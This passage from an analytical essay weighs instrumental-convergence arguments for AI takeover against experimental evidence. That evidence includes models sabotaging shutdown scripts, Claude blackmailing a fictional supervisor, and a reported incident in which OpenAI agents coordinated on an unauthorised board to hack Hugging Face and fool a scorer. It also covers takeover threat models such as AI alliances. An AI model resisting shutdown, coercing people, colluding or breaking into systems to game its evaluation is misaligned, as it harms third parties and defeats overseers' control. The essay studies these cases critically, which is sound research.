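Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank is a high c. An agent can be averse to a takeover in two ways, though, and they have different effects. It might object to what it would have to do, such as lying or hurting people, and this is the cost in the model. Or it might object to the result, a world in which people have lost control. Then it bears the cost only if it succeeds, and it tries when

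p × (1 − c) > v

With v = 0.2 and c = 0.5, an agent needs a 70% chance of success if it objects to the methods, but only 40% if it objects to the result. An agent that objects to the result would lose nothing by trying if it were sure to fail.

An AI's objections to particular methods of takeover have another weakness. Carlsmith says that an AI with many ways to take over can probably find one it doesn't object to. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. He thinks we might still be able to block most of these routes if we could reliably give an AI a long list of inhibitions against lying, manipulation, hacking, anything its developers wouldn't approve of at the time, and takeover itself. An aversion to humans losing control is harder to get around, because every successful takeover has that result.

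### When success is nearly certain

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents that have a good chance of nearly absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants, because the agent could choose the outcome it likes best. Nobody can have quite this much power in practice, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about makes only a small change in the expected utility it can get.

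Tarsney makes two exceptions, for agents that can expect something very good without seeking power (a high v) and for agents for which seeking it would have serious drawbacks (a high c). He also says we may learn little from his results about AIs in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

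Carlsmith finds the same pattern in the classic arguments for a takeover, which usually assume an AI with the decisive advantage that Bostrom described. If such an AI can take over easily and in many ways, p is close to 1, and its objections to particular methods hardly matter. If it also has no objection to the result, it attempts a takeover whenever v is less than 1, so control only has to be slightly better than cooperation. Carlsmith says that only a very weak form of instrumental convergence is needed here. Without a decisive advantage, we have to know much more about the AI's options and motives.

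Yudkowsky and Soares make the bleakest version of the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training produces preferences only loosely related to what developers wanted. A superintelligence with such preferences would not need people's work and would gain little by trading with them. It could always use more energy and matter, so it would keep building power plants, factories and computers. Even if it didn't hate people, they would die because it had used up what they need to live. It would also have a reason to get rid of people before they built a competing superintelligence.

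In the model, they expect v and c to be close to 0 and p to be close to 1, and the conclusion follows easily from those values. The disagreement is about whether the values are right. A low c requires training to fail to give the AI any real concern for people, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that this is likely.

The book's conclusion that everyone would die also requires more indifference to people than a takeover does. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that cared about people even slightly might seize control of everything else and leave them that light, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so. A proponent can correctly answer that the light still has some value, so an AI with no concern for people would take it too. But this supports the prediction of extinction only for an AI whose concern for people is almost exactly zero, or for one that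 regards them as a threat.

The likelihood of a decisive advantage depends on how fast AI improves. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" if progress is extremely rapid, but not obvious even then. The first superintelligence would arrive in a world that already contained many slightly weaker AIs, some of which would have been improving computer security and building systems to monitor it.

Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He thinks the most interesting question is how likely the agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Answering that would take a well-supported estimate of the agent's likely goals, and nobody has one.

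### Rival agents

States also want power and often have conflicting goals, but they don't inevitably destroy one another. The philosopher Rory Svarc used this comparison to criticise a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which gives instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that people will manage to align very powerful AI. Svarc added that a state may care at least a little about people in other countries.

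In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the general point but see two differences. First, states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power, and people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Second, they are considering thousands of years, and over such a period states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too. Even a one-in-a-thousand risk each year would add up to about 63% over a thousand years.

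They also suggest that people might make the danger worse by treating AIs badly. If people regularly destroyed and replaced AIs, took the products of their work and frustrated most of their goals, v could fall from 0.9 to 0.2. An agent that would never have attempted a takeover might then attempt one even with a fairly low chance of success. Sharadin's proposal of a basic income for AIs would raise v.

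Rivals usually make it less likely that any one AI could take over alone, but several AIs might do it together. Suppose each of three AIs has a 15% chance of success by itself, no aversion to a takeover and v = 0.2. None will try alone, because 0.15 is less than 0.2. Together they have a 90% chance, and each would get a third of the resources. If they value resources in proportion to their amount, joining is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 to each, so they all join. If v were 0.9, none would join.

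Carlsmith says that anyone who predicts such an alliance has to explain why the AIs could cooperate, why cooperating would be in their interests, and why they would prefer it to an arrangement that left people with a real share of control. This may be easier to explain for copies of the same model, which are more likely to have the same long-term goals. But even copies might be selfish, as clones of a selfish person would be. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that we can avoid a single AI with a decisive advantage, but his hope rests on other powerful AIs keeping it in check. If those AIs all turned against people too, together or separately, the situation would be dire.

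Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to ask whether many superintelligent AIs would be safer than one. Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of being aligned with human values. With only one AI, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. With a large number, about 30% are aligned, and if all the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones end up with roughly 30% of the resources. Humanity then survives with that share, which a cautious person would prefer to a 30% chance of having everything.

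They give three reasons why this may be too optimistic. The AIs might fight. The misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. And alignment might make AIs less capable, so the aligned ones would get a worse deal. They conclude that it is hard to tell which situation is safer.

### Whose power is lost

All of this assumes that an agent that gains power takes it from somebody else, but in Tarsney's sense of power, an agent can sometimes gain it without anyone else losing any. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each of them can therefore bring about any outcome, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time.

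This works only because the friends are willing to defer. If two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, one can be sure of getting what they want only if the other can't prevent it. Tarsney concludes that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, they are at least partly rivals for power, and an agent that seeks power will also try, to some extent, to disempower the others. He leaves the question of exactly when this holds to future work.

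An AI could become much more powerful without anybody losing power, for example by finding a cheaper way for everyone to make electricity. It could also let people overrule it, and if it did so reliably, its other abilities wouldn't stop them from getting what they wanted.

People might also lose some power without suffering a catastrophe. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment that might be at stake, and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. If a powerful neighbour largely controls a small country's defence, the country's inhabitants can still elect a government and live good lives. An AI that took control of the rest of the solar system and left people to govern the Earth would deprive them of far more. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends partly on what they would otherwise have done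 beyond Earth.

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that take power from us after we have lost control of them. He doesn't assume that people should always keep power. If people freely handed some decisions over to machines, and could still change their minds, they would have given up some power without the kind of takeover he describes.

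## What the behaviour of trained systems shows

In published experiments, language models have sabotaged a shutdown script, blackmailed a fictional supervisor and explained how they would hide from the people overseeing them. Some people cite these results as proof of instrumental convergence, and others as early signs of a takeover. The same behaviour can have different causes, so we need to know what each claim predicts before we look at the results.

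### What would count as evidence

We can test the general thesis by putting a model in the same situation many times, changing only its final goal, and offering it extra computing time. If the thesis is a good guide to the model, the model should take the extra time under many different goals, but stop taking it when we change the situation so that the time no longer helps. If the model takes the time in 60% of runs when it helps and 5% when it doesn't, usefulness explains most of the behaviour. If the second figure is 55%, usefulness explains very little, and the model is more like the agent in the keys-and-chests game that kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

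The takeover claim is about what training produces, so a model's behaviour supports it only if the goal behind that behaviour came from training. If a researcher tells a model to achieve its goal no matter what and it does, that is mainly evidence of obedience. If the claim is right, a model should also seek more power when it has more opportunity to gain it, because a better chance of success makes a takeover attempt more attractive to any agent with a reason to make one. A model that took one extra hour of computing time but ignored an unguarded data centre would be evidence against the claim.

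Several other causes could produce the same alarming transcript. The model may be following an instruction that happens to call for the behaviour. It may be imitating its training text, which contains many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. Training may have rewarded the behaviour so often that the model now produces it whether or not it helps. Or the model may detect signs of a test and produce whatever behaviour the test seems designed to elicit.

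Some of these explanations are compatible with instrumental reasoning. For example, a model could learn from novels that blackmail works and then use it to achieve a goal. Researchers have to change one thing at a time to find out what causes the behaviour.

### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran Palisade's test on thirteen leading models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls their study the most comprehensive on shutdown resistance so far.

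In the test, a model runs a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it sees a warning that the next use of the command will shut it down. If the model still answers later problems, the run counts as resistance. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

These models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% with a clarification that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% with a statement that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

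Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that these results give much reason to expect resistance when a system's actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that nothing in the test did significant harm, that it is a single study of a single task, and that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen. The last point is true only of the runs in which the user asked the model to comply. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and users won't always remember to ask.

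### Confused or determined?

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the results of a version of Palisade's test that members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team built in 2025. The model has to collect a series of maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. When it receives the third problem, it learns that its next request will shut down the machine. If it allows the shutdown, it can't submit any answers.

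The team ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem.

| Instructions and situation | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| The user warns that a shutdown message may appear and says to comply | 84% |
| The user says that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
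| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In many of the 93% of runs outside the first row's 7%, Gemini tried to submit its answers early or save its work, as a sensible employee might, rather than sabotage the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. In the second version, though, some runs included attempts to disable the shutdown script, despite the user's request.

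Each of the last three versions had no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate in each is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of these versions, with 500 runs each. Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. When they tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment, those instructions worked less well than their own wording.

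They conclude that the models were unsure which of two instructions to obey, and that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. The version with the replacement is good evidence for this. A model that valued its own existence should object more to being wiped than to having its machine switched off, and Gemini never objected to either once it was clear which instruction took priority.

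But Russell's coffee robot has no drive to survive either, and it has a reason to stay on only until it delivers the coffee. The last row of the table shows the results of a test of whether Gemini behaves the same way. Gemini resisted when a shutdown would have stopped it from finishing its task, and always complied when it had nothing left to finish. This is evidence against survival being a final goal, but it is what we would expect if survival were an instrumental one.

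We would also expect a confused model to comply with a shutdown request that comes after the task, because that request doesn't conflict with any other instruction. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep both instructions and tell the model that another program will finish the problems and submit the answers after the shutdown. A model that resists only to get the answers submitted would then have no reason to resist, while one that can't tell which instruction takes priority would still face the same conflict.

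A reader of the post argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence all along. In the reader's view, they recognised that a shutdown would get in the way of their task, but gave more weight to explicit instructions when they had them. One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists a shutdown because it would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, explained all the results. The reader answered that instrumental convergence has only ever meant narrow reasoning repeated for many tasks.

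The reader is right about what the thesis says, but the experiment used only one kind of task, so repetition across other kinds is an assumption. Whether the reason is narrow or general also matters for the takeover claim, because a narrow reason disappears when the task ends. In these tests, a clear sentence from the user was enough to outweigh it.

Gemini also showed signs of suspecting a trick. In a third of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the user had asked it to comply, this rose to 89% of non-compliant runs, or about 140 of 160. We can't tell whether the suspicion caused the disobedience, but if a model thinks it is solving a puzzle about shutdown, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if the shutdown were real.

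Researchers at Google DeepMind regard these results as evidence that ambiguous instructions can cause accidents, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Such an accident could be serious if the system were managing something more important than a set of maths problems.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes avoiding some of these difficulties by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For instance, one could ask a model when a company should replace an outdated AI system, then check whether it applies the same standard when the model itself is the outdated system. A double standard would be evidence of a preference that doesn't depend on any unfinished task.

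### Blackmail and imitation

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) includes probably the most famous of these experiments. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could work out from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

This is more worrying than the maths test, because the model tried to coerce a person. Staying in operation would also serve almost any goal it might have had. But the emails make blackmail the obvious next event in the story, since the supervisor has a secret, the model has a deadline, and there is little else it could use. A model that has learned to continue human text might produce the blackmail for that reason.

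Changing the scenario could help separate these explanations. The emails could say that the replacement system would pursue the same goal just as well. Bostrom's argument about successors implies that an agent with only an instrumental reason to survive would then lose little by being replaced. A model acting out a story about a threatened machine might still blackmail the supervisor.

Imitation might also explain a behaviour that researchers at the University of California call "peer preservation", in which AI models act to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models may be copying a pattern from human data, since people protect loved ones and sometimes strangers. The researchers also suggest that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or even "something resembling AI solidarity".

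Instrumental convergence can't explain why a model protects another model if the other's survival doesn't help it with its own task. Such a model might still be hard to control. The protective behaviour would also be harder to remove by changing the model's incentives, because it wouldn't depend on being useful.

### Seventy-six written scenarios

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios in six categories: avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The scenarios give the model various objectives, so the benchmark comes closer than the shutdown tests to covering a wide range of goals. But the situation changes along with the objective, so we can't tell which one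 caused an answer.

The model also only has to describe what it would do. In one scenario, it is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics may disrupt. The model is told to give its plan, including "steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", so it is following instructions if it lists some covert steps.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scenarios to measure how much instrumental behaviour depends on instructions. It adds a short ending to each prompt that either encourages the model to protect its ability to act or tells it to be transparent and accept being overruled. If the rate of instrumental behaviour differs greatly between the two endings, the benchmark is largely measuring how well the model follows instructions.

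Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and was finally trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer was right or a program passed its tests. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

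After the imitation stage, 25.0% of the model's answers counted as instrumental. The share rose to 38.2% after the comparison stage and peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 22.4% by step 800 and 11.8% in the final version. Between the imitation stage and the final version, the model stopped giving an instrumental answer in 13 scenarios and started giving one in three. For a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% after the imitation stage to 22.4% in the final version.

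The decline is evidence against the claim that every kind of reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to seek power. If that were true, the rate should have stayed high or continued to rise. The decline is weaker evidence about instrumental convergence, because gathering resources or deceiving a supervisor doesn't usually help with a maths problem that a program marks. Alparslan and colleagues make this point and warn against using their results to argue that such training is safe.

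The rates also depend almost entirely on GPT-4o's judgement. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. It agreed with GPT-4o on 75.0% of them after the imitation stage, 55.3% at the peak and 88.2% at the end. But a judge that never labelled an answer instrumental would have agreed on 75.0%, 53.9% and 88.2%. The average gap between the two models' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score, both after the imitation stage (0.303) and at the end (0.224). The simplest explanation is that Gemini gave nearly every answer a score of zero. If so, its scores don't confirm the rise and fall in GPT-4o's scores.

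The experiment also cut each response off at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the model reasoned at greater length later in training, it may sometimes have reached this limit before describing a plan.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed this as a test of whether they would seek power, and the target was real. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who had made the case for the takeover claim in 2022. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

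OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could communicate with one another.

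According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

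Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), said the agents had been looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found a slightly different motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct data for any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the data in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

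Their belief was false. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in what they already had.

METR's investigators used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the AI systems they relied on made a number of mistakes.

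Gemini often considered whether its shutdown was part of a puzzle, but the agents here seem to have known they were going beyond their task. In the sample METR examined for this, agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

Some agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, one vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely made much difference. Only three to six agents considered reporting the activity to a person, and none did.

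### Which claim the incident supports

The incident fits the general thesis well. The agents had different pieces of software to break into, yet they pursued the same means: information about the scorer, credentials and better access to the internet. They spent days on this, in a real environment and against their instructions, so the incident also supports the pursuit claim. But all their goals were versions of one goal, to pass this benchmark, so we can't infer that an agent with a very different goal would have done the same.

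There is also some evidence that the agents gave up a means when it stopped being useful. One of the main coordinators sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software it was supposed to attack. When they found nothing, it seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face. METR notes that the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of time.

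The agents' attitude to their own survival is more revealing. Many believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, because the imagined scorer would see that they had obtained the answer improperly. Other agents then asked some of them to carry out experiments that would probably end their own runs but might give the group useful information. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated but agreed, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and "Sacrifice rational".

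An agent with a drive to survive would presumably have refused, but one that valued staying in operation only as a means to passing would have little reason to refuse once it thought it couldn't pass. Another agent, which still expected to pass, abandoned a risky experiment shortly before it was due to finish. It thought the experiment could help only if the existing method failed, which it considered less than 5% likely, and it put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%. This comparison of benefits and drawbacks separates the pursuit claim from the usefulness claim.

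Each agent's own task alone can't explain the sacrifices, since an agent with no chance of passing gained nothing by helping others pass. Either the agents cared about the success of the group or they had a habit of cooperating. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

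The takeover claim requires the goal to come from training. The users assigned the tasks but told the agents to use only the specified flaw, so obedience can't explain the attack. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and CyberScoop reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Training may therefore have strengthened a habit of doing whatever it takes to get a passing score. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigations like this should answer that question, among others, but it was outside the scope of the August report.

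The agents' attempts to fool or tamper with the scorer look like an early version of what Cotra expected from Alex, the system in her essay. The agents that gave up their own runs fit her prediction less well, at least if we assume each agent would want a high score for itself.

More agents also took part as the opportunity grew. At first only about a fifth of the agents on the message board were involved with Hugging Face. After one of them showed that it could read files on the company's servers, the proportion rose to more than 90% within hours. The takeover claim predicts this pattern, but the agents were also watching one another, so some may have joined because their peers had, and not because the chance of success had improved.

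No one has found evidence that the agents took the attack further than the benchmark gave them a reason to. They tried hard to deceive the automated scorer and get past security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they aimed to avoid detection by people. Agents preparing to seize control would have had a strong reason to hide from people. The investigators warn that their searches could have missed clearer examples, and they didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents also had unusual freedom. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on its public systems would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

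On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. A commenter suggested a simpler reading, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This reading describes instrumental convergence and makes the incident no less worrying. It explains how agents with no interest in power for its own sake came to break into a company.

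### The results compared

The table sets the main results against the tests at the start of this section.

| Result | Where the goal came from | Did the means serve it? | Did the goal vary? | How far the pursuit went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's shutdown tests | The prompt: solve maths problems | Yes, because a shutdown would interrupt the task | No, only the instructions about shutdown | The model bypassed a shutdown script and kept solving problems |
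| Google DeepMind's re-analysis | The prompt: submit maths answers | Yes, except when the shutdown came after the task | No, but the timing and priority of the shutdown did | Some attempts to disable the script, and none once the priorities were clear |
| Blackmail scenario in *Agentic Misalignment* | Unclear, since the model may have been continuing a story | Yes, for almost any goal | A single scenario can't settle this | A threat against a fictional supervisor |
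| OLMo-3 on InstrumentalEval | The prompts, which set various objectives | Often, within the written scenario | Yes, but the situation changed with it | Written plans only |
| Hugging Face incident | Assigned tasks, and possibly habits from training | The agents thought so, but they could already have passed | Only between tasks in the same benchmark | About 700 agents took part in breaking into a real company |
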